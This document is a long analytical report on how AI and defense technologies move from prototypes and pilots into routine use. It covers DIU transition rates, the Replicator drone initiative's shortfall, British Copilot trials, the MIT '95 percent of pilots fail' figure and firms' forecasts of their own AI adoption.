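The valley of death is largely a problem of timing. Suppose the Air Force successfully tests software that predicts engine failures in January 2027. Research money paid for the test, but supplying the software to every base takes procurement or operating money, which Congress grants separately. The Pentagon plans its budgets about two years ahead, so its fiscal 2028 request is nearly finished by the time of the test. The software has to wait for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, 21 months after the test. The wait will be longer if that fiscal year starts under a stopgap law.

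The company has to pay its staff while it waits. If 20 people work on the software at $200,000 a year each, the wait costs $7 million. DIU's prototype awards averaged about $3.8 million, going by the totals in GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). A large contractor can absorb that cost, but a start-up may run out of cash or give up on military customers.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) took an average of 197 days to award a prototype contract in fiscal 2023, according to *Defense Innovation Unit transitioned 10 commercial prototypes to DOD users* (Edwards, 2024). Building and testing the prototype usually takes another one to two years. The Navy finished testing two small undersea vehicles from DIU in 2019 and signed a production contract for one of them in 2023.

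The office that tests a tool also seldom pays for its long-term use. DIU provided less than 10 percent of the money for its prototypes and partners such as the Air Force provided the rest, so a partner usually wanted the product enough to fund a test. But production may need years of funding from a different office, whose budget is already committed. DIU officials told GAO that a prototype can work and still fail to get long-term funding.

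Some obstacles have little to do with budgets. Owen West, then DIU's director, told Congress in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026) that commercial products often get stuck waiting for security approval, access to classified systems or a place to run tests. He said the office was exploring a package of services to deal with these problems early.

Congress has also provided money to move products from development into first production. One Pentagon fund for this purpose has awarded more than $1 billion, according to the War Department. It gave $16.8 million to an AI system that identifies aircraft on the cameras guarding Washington's airspace. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report*, that award sped up the new cameras by several years. If so, lack of money was the main cause of the delay.

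### What DIU's transition rate counts

DIU made 450 prototype awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 and reported that 62 of them, or 14 percent, had led to production. The summary of GAO's report says that 51 percent of completed prototypes made the transition to production, but the body of the report describes that figure as a share of the projects with at least one completed prototype. DIU often pays several companies to work on the same project, and one success is apparently enough for the whole project to count.

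The share of prototypes that lead to production depends on whether one counts projects or agreements. GAO closely examined six projects, which together had 22 prototype agreements. By November 2024, three of the six projects (50 percent) had led to a production award, but only five of the 22 agreements (23 percent) had. GAO chose mostly larger projects at different stages, so neither figure is a rate for DIU as a whole.

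One of the other three projects, Harmonious Rook, uses AI and commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation. GAO lists no production award for it, but officials said that three of its four prototypes were already supplying data for operations in several organizations. A count of production contracts would miss that use.

The newest figures are for fiscal 2024. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, West's predecessor, Beck (2025), reported 81 new awards and 13 transitions, which would bring the totals to 531 awards and 75 transitions.

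| Fiscal year | New awards | Transitions that year | DIU's cumulative rate | All transitions as a share of all awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 17 | 47% | About 14% |
| 2023 | 90 | 10 | 51% | About 14% |
| 2024 | 81 | 13 | 56% | About 14% |

DIU's rate rose by nine points in two years, while the share of all awards barely moved. New awards lower the 14 percent figure immediately, but they don't affect DIU's rate until a prototype is complete. DIU's rate rose even in fiscal 2023, when transitions fell from 17 to 10, because it is cumulative and a prototype finished years ago can still win a production contract. Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024) reports that DIU explained the fall by saying the yearly number depends on how long prototypes take, how well they work, and whether a partner is ready and has funds. A change of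 seven transitions in one year is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

The 14 percent figure is too low to use as the odds for a new award. DIU had made 171 of the 531 awards in the previous two years, so many of those prototypes were still in progress. Excluding all 171 awards raises the share to about a fifth. Even then, a company that lost to a rival on the same project counts as a failure, although the military got what it wanted.

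The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) also defines transition fairly generously. Its definition requires a completed prototype and a production or service contract with a US government body. DIU includes contracts under which agencies order as needed, and listings in the General Services Administration's catalog, which let agencies buy a product but don't oblige any of them to. DIU values its 62 transitions at $5.5 billion, but that figure is the sum of their contract ceilings, not of actual purchases.

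None of these rates is specific to AI. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU FY22 Transitions* (2023) attributes nine of the first 52 transitions to its AI portfolio, but doesn't give the number of AI prototypes. DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026) reports that DIU is merging its seven portfolios into three, none of them for AI. This will make an AI rate harder to calculate.

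In May 2026, West gave Congress no new count of prototype transitions and said the only measure of transition that matters is combat power in the hands of troops. In July, he promised public scorecards that would include fielded capabilities. By October, West was on leave and Travis Metz was leading DIU (Vincent 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*).

### Prototype spending and production spending

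DIU accounts for a small part of the Pentagon's prototyping. In fiscal 2024 the department obligated more than $16 billion on other transaction agreements (OTAs) for prototypes and about $2 billion on OTAs for production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The ratio of these dollar amounts gives almost no indication of how many prototypes reach production.

The main problem is that production often moves to a standard contract, which the Pentagon does not systematically trace back to the prototype. GAO followed 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OTAs. Ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts before production, partly because those give the government more insight into costs. Only two planned to use the option that lets the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without a new competition. Even if all ten succeeded, their production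 contracts would not count toward the $2 billion.

The Pentagon asks its contracting staff to report follow-on standard contracts by hand once a year. They reported 48 for fiscal 2023, but GAO found that only seven were standard contracts and most of the others were OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form. The department has agreed to set up a proper tracking system.

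Some of the prototype money buys equipment for regular use. Two of the 18 programs build satellites entirely under prototype agreements and replace them with newer versions about every five years. The programs planned to have more than 100 satellites in orbit by 2026. A satellite in daily service can therefore appear in GAO's data as a prototype.

Production money can go to equipment that troops never use regularly. The Army obligated about $1.4 billion for Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles under a production agreement. After technical problems and delays, it planned a new competition for a prototype of the next version.

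Dividing the two sums would be misleading even with perfect records, because they measure dollars in a single year. Production spending in 2024 follows from earlier years' prototypes, and production usually costs far more per project. Suppose ten prototypes cost $10 million each and one leads to a $500 million order. Production spending is then five times prototype spending, although nine of the ten prototypes led to no order.

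### The second valley

A production contract may last only a year or two. In *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Brian Katz calls the gap between production and a program of record a "second valley of death." Production brings yearly purchases worth tens of millions of dollars, while a program of record has multiyear funding of $100 million or more in the Pentagon's five-year budget plan.

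Katz gives three reasons companies get stuck there. The commands that use a product can pay for small quantities but rarely control long-term budgets. A new program usually needs money from an existing one, which has its own contractors and supporters. And as the decision moves up toward service headquarters and Congress, more people can block it and fewer are responsible for the results.

Katz works for Vannevar, a venture-backed defense company that could benefit from the changes the essay recommends, and the essay gives no figure for how many companies fail to cross. But the mechanism it describes fits the budget process, and DIU's records provide a rough measure. Of the 52 products that had transitioned by the end of fiscal 2022, 16 (31 percent) had entered a program of record. Seventeen of the 52 had transitioned only that year. If none of those 17 had had time to enter a program of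 record, the rate for the other 35 would be 46 percent.

Lasting funding is a less reliable sign of use for AI software than for drones or vehicles. A headquarters can pay for a chatbot subscription from its operating budget every year, and thousands of people can use it daily, without a program of record. The military may also drop such a tool more easily, because canceling a subscription takes less effort than closing a program.

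### What small-business awards show

The military also funds early technology through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which gives research awards to small companies. SBIR's success figures need particular care because, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the program counts any follow-on investment as a successful transition. DIU competes with SBIR for attention and money, but its objection is reasonable, since follow-on investment could pay for more research.

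*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test of what these awards achieve. From 2018 the Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR competition side by side. In conventional competitions it specified what it wanted, while in open ones companies proposed their own ideas. One conventional competition, which the researchers cite in Microeconomic Insights, asked companies to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials".

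*Opening up Military Innovation* compares companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost the same competition. The two groups should be much alike apart from the award, so a later difference between them is probably due to winning. The paper measures military adoption by whether a company later won defense contracts outside SBIR, and commercial innovation by venture funding and patents.

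Winning an open award increased both, while winning a conventional award increased neither but did raise a company's chances of winning more SBIR awards. A long list of SBIR awards is therefore poor evidence that the military is adopting a company's product. A contract from outside the program is much better evidence, though it could be for a different product.

The conventional result is surprising, because one might expect the military to buy a product it asked for. Perhaps the people who write the research topics often don't control purchasing, which is the same split that leaves DIU's prototypes without a buyer. The study doesn't establish this, but it suggests that some of the attrition depends on how the military chooses projects, not only on how hard the technology is.

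### From 100 awards to lasting programs

These figures can be combined into a rough estimate. Take 100 prototype awards, each for a separate project:

| Stage | Number left | Rate used | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | 100 | | |
| Completed prototype | 80 | 80% | Assumed |
| Production contract | 41 | 51% | Measured by DIU, fiscal 2016–23 |
| Program of record, low case | 8 | 20% | Assumed |
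| Program of record, middle case | 13 | 31% | Measured by DIU, fiscal 2016–22 |
| Program of record, high case | 20 | 50% | Assumed |

The estimate of 13 programs of record depends heavily on each award being for a separate project. DIU's 51 percent is the rate for projects, so it is too high for individual awards when several companies share a project. DIU has signed 14 production contracts per 100 awards, or about 21 excluding the newest awards. Applying the 31 percent to those figures gives only four to seven programs of record.

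An analyst asking whether the military will get a certain kind of tool should therefore use the table. Someone asking whether one company's prototype will survive should start from the lower figures, unless that company is the only one on the project. Both estimates apply DIU's experience to other offices, which may choose riskier projects or have less help finding a buyer. They also leave out tools like Harmonious Rook that people use without a production contract.

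### Good filtering or waste

Prototypes exist to find out what works, so a low transition rate is not necessarily a bad sign. An office whose prototypes all reached production would probably be testing only safe ideas. DIU officials told GAO that a rate of roughly 50 percent reflected a reasonable amount of risk.

The Army was right to cancel its project to extend the range of its self-propelled howitzer. The new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing, so the Army stopped testing in December 2022 and canceled the project the next year. Buying the howitzer anyway would have raised the transition rate, even though soldiers would have had a worse gun.

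But the Army might have avoided some of that cost by starting with more mature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast-track development route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Dropping a project that fails its tests is good filtering, but less impressive if the weakness was obvious at the start.

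The transition rate doesn't show whether an office is rejecting prototypes that failed or wasting ones that worked. Two offices could each complete 100 prototypes and put 50 into production, a transition rate of 50 percent. Suppose all 50 passed their tests, but the first office had 55 that passed and the second had 90. The first office then wasted five working prototypes and the second wasted 40.

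To tell such offices apart, an analyst would need several facts about each prototype:

- whether it passed its tests, as recorded before anyone decided on funding
- the reason it stopped, such as poor performance, a better rival, no security approval or no money
- the dates when testing ended and production funding began
- whether the people who tested it wanted to keep it
- whether the military later bought something similar

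A later purchase of something similar would suggest that the need was real and the military paid twice to meet it. The purchase could also mean that the later product was better, so the test results still matter. Katz proposes that Congress require a decision to "scale, defer, or sunset" each product that gets bridge funding, which would at least create a dated record of these choices.

DIU may already have much of the most important information. Beck describes "success memos" for prototypes that worked, and one of these memos allowed the Navy to start negotiating for production. If DIU published how many prototypes had such a memo but no production contract two years later, outsiders could see how often working products stall.

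## Checking deliveries and field trials

A buyer can sign a production contract and pay every invoice for a product that doesn't work or that nobody uses. To rule this out, an analyst needs records showing whether the product arrived, whether it works and whether people use it.

Delivery counts are the most direct evidence that equipment has arrived, but a drone may count as delivered when it leaves the factory, when the government accepts it or when a trained unit receives it. Training records are useful because few units train on equipment they never expect to get. Usage logs are even better, but outsiders rarely see them.

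Test reports can show whether a product works under the conditions the testers chose. US military test reports are becoming less dependable. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports a watchdog's finding that staff cuts have let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that the Pentagon has sharply cut back testing. The lack of a bad test report is therefore now weaker evidence that a product works.

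Repeat orders are good evidence only if they are for the same product. AeroVironment makes the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles an area and then dives into its target. In May 2026 the Army made a new agreement with the company, but for a different model, the Switchblade 400 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Army evidently still wants this kind of weapon, but the agreement doesn't show that soldiers liked the 600.

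### Replicator's promised thousands

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose in battle and numerous enough to offset China's advantage in ships and missiles. The military services would buy most of them, and DIU would coordinate. The Pentagon later put the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

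The deadline fell in August 2025. T.S. Allen, who had run the project at DIU until early that summer, said at an event on August 21 that by the time he left, his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put thousands more on contract (Brookings Institution, *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025).

Most later accounts of the shortfall trace back to that remark. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) states that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the summer, citing "one former defense official". The 2026 version repeats the sentence and links to the Brookings event, so the official is almost certainly Allen. News reports provide some separate support. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* attributes the figure to several current and former officials, and The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed a dozen people, also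 concluded that the number was apparently in the hundreds. The exact count is classified.

Allen's figure of "hundreds" dates from early summer, two or three months before the deadline at the end of August. The first deliveries came in May 2024, so the Pentagon had taken about a year to deliver that many. To reach even 2,000 by the deadline, it would have had to deliver more than 1,000 systems in the remaining months, so it probably missed the target by a wide margin.

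Official statements gave little hint of this. The fullest insider account is by Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, published in June 2026. Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* compares the official claims with the Congressional Research Service's account and with reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Together the sources give this sequence:

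| Date | What officials said | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Hicks promises thousands within two years | The Pentagon has not yet chosen any systems |
| May 2024 | Hicks announces the first deliveries | Congress has passed the year's defense budget six months late |
| January 2025 | Hicks says Replicator is "on track" | Days later a new administration takes over |
| June 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells Congress of "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands | Allen leaves at about this time, with hundreds delivered |
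| Late August 2025 | An unnamed official promises a "successful transition" and gives no numbers | The deadline passes |
| September 2025 | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says Replicator "will continue" | The Congressional Research Service reports "only hundreds", and the Journal reports technical trouble |
| December 2025 | The commander for the Indo-Pacific says it is "very much alive" | Special Operations Command has taken over the project |

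Hegseth's statement is a good example of wording to watch for. Strides "toward" fielding thousands are compatible with having fielded very few.

The Journal found that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. Some were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon picked them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones at once. Asia Times lists faults from tests, including failed rudders on uncrewed boats, software that misidentified objects and weaknesses in the Switchblade 600's communications. In the summer of 2025, a software glitch caused two autonomous boats to collide off California, and DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator.

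Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's deputy director, argued at the Brookings event that accidents are what testing is for. That's fair for a prototype, and a program with no failed tests would probably learn very little. But a program that is still finding basic faults in its control software a month or two before its deadline isn't ready to give troops thousands of systems.

### Thousands on contract

Allen called the result "a win and sort of mission accomplished" because thousands more systems were on contract and still coming off the assembly line. Allen was counting systems on order, but the promise was to field them.

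Accounts of the same speech differed a lot. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) omits the "sort of" from its headline. MeriTalk, a trade site, called the result "major progress", while the Congressional Research Service took the speech as evidence of a shortfall. All three accounts rely on the same speech, so they count as one source.

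Hicks and Sherman write, more cautiously, that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by the deadline, and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. No public count shows whether it did. If it did, Replicator was late rather than a failure, and a forecaster should treat those outcomes differently.

Their other defense is that Replicator taught the Pentagon to buy faster, and decent evidence supports part of this. Confirming what commanders need and choosing systems to meet it usually takes one to two years. Replicator did both in under four months by having offices work in parallel, and the first systems reached troops nine months after the announcement. Allen also described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later it had several kinds, and the commander considered them among the brigade's most lethal weapons. His staff then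 spent about an hour going through a "laundry list" of things to fix.

Some of the speed came from choosing products that already existed. Ukraine was using the Switchblade 600 before Replicator began, and Kumar recalled that its production was then still "in the single digits". Ordering a known product faster is useful, but it's easier than getting a new one into service. Kumar said some of the newer systems chosen had not succeeded within the two years.

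It is also unclear whether the faster methods outlasted the project. Doug Beck, the former head of DIU, said Hegseth was taking its approach further. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator was not a template for Hegseth's reforms, but one of many examples of bypassing the existing system. Both had reasons to say this, since Beck had overseen Replicator and a new administration rarely wants to credit the previous one. A better test would compare the months from selection to delivery for similar drones bought before and after Replicator.

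Larger purchase plans don't prove adoption either. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition. In September 2026 these were still planned purchases, as Replicator's thousands of drones had been in 2023.

### Warnings in the public record

Several public records pointed to a shortfall before the deadline. None was conclusive, but together they justified doubting that Replicator was on track.

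The earliest sign was the budget calendar. Hicks and Sherman write that their plan assumed Congress would pass budgets more or less normally. Instead, the fiscal 2024 budget came six months late, and for fiscal 2025 Congress passed only a stopgap covering the whole year. Anyone following appropriations would have known by March 2025 that neither year's budget had passed normally.

Budget quantities were another warning. Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Field More Than 1,000 Switchblade 600 Attack Drones* reports that the Army's vice chief of staff apparently said in June 2024 that the service would buy and field more than 1,000 Switchblade 600s over the next year. Yet under the program that buys them, the Army requested 434 rounds for fiscal 2025 and 294 for fiscal 2026, a total of 728 over two years, according to The Defense Post. The Army could have bought more, because Replicator also used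 money moved from other programs, but an analyst could have asked where the rest would come from.

According to the 2026 budget text, as copied by HigherGov, part of the request was to complete the Army's original requirement for these weapons, with deliveries beginning in October 2026, 14 months after Replicator's deadline. However many weapons had arrived by the time of the request, the Army still had fewer than it originally required.

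Dividing the budget by the price per round would also have helped. The 2026 request was about $68 million for the 294 rounds and their launch controls, or roughly $231,000 per round. At that price, a year of Replicator's funding ($500 million) would buy fewer than 2,200 rounds, with nothing left for boats or software. The program could therefore reach "multiple thousands" only if much of what it bought was considerably cheaper.

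AeroVironment, the supplier, also gave a warning on its March 4, 2025 earnings call, disclosing that high winds and wildfires in Southern California had interrupted its production. Hicks and Sherman cite the call in a footnote and point out that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers. But it made the best-known Replicator weapon, and less than six months remained before the deadline.

The official check on Replicator came too late and is not public. In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general announced that it would evaluate how well the chosen systems met the needs of Indo-Pacific Command (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2024). The resulting report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), appeared on September 2, 2025, and is classified, with no redacted version. Later that month the Belfer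 Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* still repeated DIU's report that Replicator was on track as of August. Because DIU runs the project, its progress report counts as a stated priority, even when a university center republishes it.

### Trials of office assistants

It is easy to confirm that office software has been delivered, because an administrator can switch on 20,000 licenses in an afternoon, but much harder to find out whether it helps.

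Between September 30 and December 31, 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In its 2025 report on the trial, the Government Digital Service found that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82 percent would not want to go back to working without Copilot. When the government announced the results, it converted the daily saving into nearly two weeks per person per year.

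The 26-minute figure came from a survey in which participants estimated their own time savings. Nobody timed them, and the trial didn't compare them with similar staff who had no access. People who enjoy a tool may overestimate how much time it saves and may forget the time they spent correcting its drafts. The annual figure is the same estimate multiplied by the working days in a year, so it adds no evidence.

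The Department for Business and Trade ran a separate evaluation over the same three months, with 1,000 Copilot licenses. Volunteers received 70 percent of the licenses, and randomly chosen staff received the rest. About 300 people agreed to let evaluators analyze their data. The evaluators used diaries, interviews, usage data and observed sessions in which people with and without Copilot did the same tasks.

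The observed sessions gave mixed results:

| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analyzing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

Users reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the observed sessions contradicted this. The sessions were too small to measure reliably how much time Copilot saves, but they are good evidence that people can misjudge the savings.

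The department found no robust evidence that saved time had led to higher productivity, but the evaluators noted that productivity had not been a main aim and that they had collected little data on it. Headlines that Copilot doesn't raise productivity therefore went too far. To measure productivity, the evaluators would have needed a count of finished work, such as cases closed or letters answered, and a comparison group.

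Usage data suggest another reason for caution. The department's users averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to match the cross-government average for time saved. Summarizing a long meeting might save that much time, but help with an email wouldn't.

#### Newer trials

In October 2025 the British government announced that, in a larger trial, more than 30,000 health service staff at 90 organizations had saved an average of 43 minutes a day with Copilot. That figure also relied on what staff reported, so it doesn't confirm the earlier one.

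*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports the best-designed trial of this kind. They randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 firms got access to an assistant and measured the effect from software records instead of workers' memories. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. Microsoft employed three of the four researchers, but random assignment and automatic records leave less room for bias than a survey does.

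Two hours a week is about 24 minutes a day, close to what British civil servants estimated, so their average may have been roughly right even if many individual estimates were not. But Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the amount or mix of work people did, so the time saved did not visibly increase output.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when METR allowed them to use it. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI, but people have presumably not become better at judging their own speed. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers appeared to be faster with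 AI. The size of the effect was hard to measure, partly because many of them no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Their reluctance is arguably better evidence of routine use than the speed test.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that, according to MIT, 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that develops technology for connecting AI agents. This is the same study that found widespread use of personal chatbots at work.

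The 95 percent figure comes from a funnel for custom or task-specific AI tools. About 60 percent of organizations had looked into such tools, 20 percent had reached a pilot and 5 percent had put one into successful use. The other 95 percent includes the 40 percent that had never looked into these tools and the 40 percent that had looked but never started a pilot, so it is not the failure rate of pilots.

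Of the 20 percent that reached a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate by the study's own figures is 75 percent. Even that is probably too high. A pilot that began shortly before the interview would count as a failure because it had not finished. Success also required users or executives to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that staff used every day might not qualify if it had no visible effect on profit.

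The sample can't support a precise rate. If the percentages describe the 52 organizations that gave interviews, 5 percent is two or three of them. The researchers recruited their survey respondents at industry conferences and did not check the answers against company accounts.

Other figures in the report conflict with the headline. Roughly 80 percent of organizations had explored or piloted general-purpose chatbots, and nearly 40 percent had deployed them. Projects with outside partners reached deployment about two-thirds of the time, which would be impossible if 95 percent of all pilots failed. The press's misreading has a basis in the report, whose summary says that 95 percent of organizations are getting "zero return". The remedy it recommends, AI that learns and connects to other systems, is close to what NANDA works on.

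The study is reasonable evidence that in early 2025 few companies could identify a large financial gain from custom AI tools. It does not provide a base rate for pilots, and it is too old to describe the tools of late 2026.

### Accounts, weekly users and tasks done

User counts for government chat tools can measure at least five things. The number of accounts shows only how many people have access. The number of people who have ever used a tool never falls, even if everyone stops using it. Weekly users include people who asked a single question. Daily users are a better sign of habit, and completed tasks are better still because they measure work rather than visits.

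Simple arithmetic can test whether official counts are consistent. For GenAI.mil, officials have claimed about half a million near-daily users and, later, more than 2 million users in one week. Half a million people using the portal on five days would produce 2.5 million daily visits, counting each person once a day. The other 1.5 million would add at least one visit each, bringing the total to at least 4 million, or an average of 800,000 people per working day. If the Pentagon published daily counts averaging 400,000, at least one of the two claims would be wrong.

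A single week can also be unusual. If commanders tell everyone to complete an online course on the portal by Friday, the weekly count will jump and then fall back. A monthly series is much more informative than a record week, and the share of January's new users who are still active in June is better than either.

Counts of prompts, the requests that people type, are an unreliable measure of how many tasks AI helped with. Someone who gets five bad answers before a good one sends six prompts for a single task, and automated agents can send thousands without anyone at the keyboard. To count tasks, an agency would have to define a finished piece of work, such as a report that a supervisor accepted, and record whether AI helped to produce it. Few agencies publish anything like that. The Department for Business and Trade came closer than most by reporting actions per user. About two-thirds of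 its users opened Copilot at least once a week, but the average was barely more than one action per user a day, so the weekly figure alone would overstate adoption.

### Demonstration, trial or routine use

Organizations tend to describe a project as one stage further along than it is. The questions below are meant to correct for that. When the answers fall in different columns, as they sometimes will, the earlier stage is usually the safer description. For example, ordinary soldiers operated the Army brigade's drones, but the evidence for the drones came from exercises and they still needed a long list of repairs, so they belong under "trial".

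| Question | Demonstration | Trial | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it? | The developer's own staff | Volunteers or selected units, often with extra help | Ordinary staff with ordinary training |
| Who picks the tasks? | The seller | The evaluators or the participants | Nobody, since the work arrives anyway |
| Who pays? | The seller or an innovation office | A temporary budget | The users' regular budget |
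| When does it end? | The same day | On a date fixed in advance | When somebody decides to stop |
| What happens if it breaks? | The presenter restarts it | Staff go back to the old method | Work is delayed until someone repairs it |
| What is the best record? | A video or press release | An evaluation with a comparison group | Usage logs over many months, repairs and repeat orders |

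## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Budgets, contracts and trial reports describe things that have already happened, but most people who consult them want to know what will happen next. Some of these records appear months or years before regular use begins. Researchers have measured that gap for only a few of them.

### How far ahead each record looks

| Record | What it helps predict | Typical lead | Basis for the lead time |
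|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' answers about their next six months | The share of firms using AI | 6 months | Measured against later answers |
| Budget request | An appropriation | 6 months if Congress is on time, often 10 or more | Measured from public dates |
| Appropriation | Contracts | Almost a year for half of the money | Measured for one unusual act |
| Obligation | Delivery | Days for software licenses, a year or more for many weapons | Guess, unless the contract gives a delivery date |
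| Job posting for an AI integrator | A working system | 6 to 18 months | Guess |
| Repeat order | Continued use | The length of the new order, often a year | Guess |

The Pentagon explained its 2027 request in April 2026, six months before the fiscal year began. If the next stopgap funding bill lasts until February or March, the Pentagon will have waited ten or eleven months for an answer from Congress.

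Budget requests tend to predict totals better than single programs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) compared the 2027 request for selected weapon systems with what Congress proposed. The House would authorize $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon requested, and House appropriators would provide $3.2 billion less. These differences are small beside the $285.6 billion for procurement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft. The Senate Armed Services Committee matched the requested total but changed the amounts for certain weapons.

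The lead time for job postings is a guess that allows time to fill the post and then build something. Hosseini and Lichtinger followed firms after they advertised for integrators, but measured junior hiring, not when the AI came into regular use. An analyst who knows one industry well could improve on the guess by finding the first job ad and the first month of regular use for each of 20 AI systems now in use. The median gap would be a measured lead time. The sample would leave out ads that led to nothing, so it couldn't show how often an ad leads to a working system.

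A repeat order is mainly evidence that the buyer is satisfied now. A forecast based on a renewal can be wrong even one year out, as it would have been for FEMA's damage-assessment system.

### Firms' own forecasts of their AI use

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper, Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) tested firms' predictions of their own AI use. Using the Census Bureau's business survey, they compared the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it six months later.

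In late 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed. For a while after that, adoption was lower than expected and then higher. In the last quarter of 2025 over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

The 14 percent is hard to reconcile with an earlier Census paper. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported that the rate rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent in late February 2024, a 46 percent increase. The two papers may average the surveys differently. But the 2024 paper contains a clearer case of overoptimism. Firms expected the rate to rise 1.2 points, to about 6.6 percent, by early fall 2024. Growth figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that it rose only about 0.3 points, to about 5.7 percent.

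On average, firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). But the national rate moved slowly for most of the period. It rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in September 2025, or about 1.6 points every six months, so always predicting no change would have missed by about the same amount. The 2-point error is more impressive if BEA averaged across separate industries, because some of them moved much faster.

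These answers signaled a change in the trend before it happened, which is better evidence of their value. Goldschlag, of the think tank EIG, found that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still following its earlier trend. Actual use sped up about six months later, at the beginning of 2025, which a forecast that extended the trend line would have missed.

Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve, in which firms get better at predicting their own AI use, though BEA wants a longer series to confirm it. Newer figures don't fit the idea very well. The Census Bureau reports that between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By mid-October, 24.6 percent were using it, so the forecast from firms surveyed in April was at least 1.6 points too low. It was still far better than a no-change forecast, which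 would have been at least 4.6 points too low.

#### Are statements worthless?

The BEA test suggests that analysts should give some weight to the plans organizations report on the Census form. The form asks a manager about one firm and the next six months, and the manager has no audience because the bureau keeps individual answers confidential. The test doesn't justify relying on earnings calls, where executives speak to investors and where Li found that more AI talk was not followed by more AI staff.

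Firms' reasons for adopting AI predicted later outcomes less well. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–18 with later data on their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount in industries where firms had wanted to automate tasks. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show what happened at the firms that used AI.

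That problem affects the six-month test too. Suppose 20 out of 100 firms expect to use AI. Ten of them do, and so do 11 firms that didn't expect to. The 20 percent forecast is close to the 21 percent result, even though half of the firms that expected to use AI didn't. The Census Bureau surveys the same firms every 12 weeks, so researchers with access to the individual answers could match each firm's prediction with its answer 24 weeks later. Until somebody does, the test supports using expectations to forecast the national rate, but not to predict whether a particular company will use AI.

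The questions don't match perfectly either. The bureau asks whether a firm will be using AI "during the next six months", but measures actual use over the past two weeks. A firm that predicted it would use AI, tried it in the second month and dropped it in the fourth was right, but still counts as a nonuser. Expectations from the six months before the wording was broadened in November 2025 can't be tested either, because firms made the prediction under one definition and reported the result under another. The switch to "Super Intelligence" may cause the same problem.

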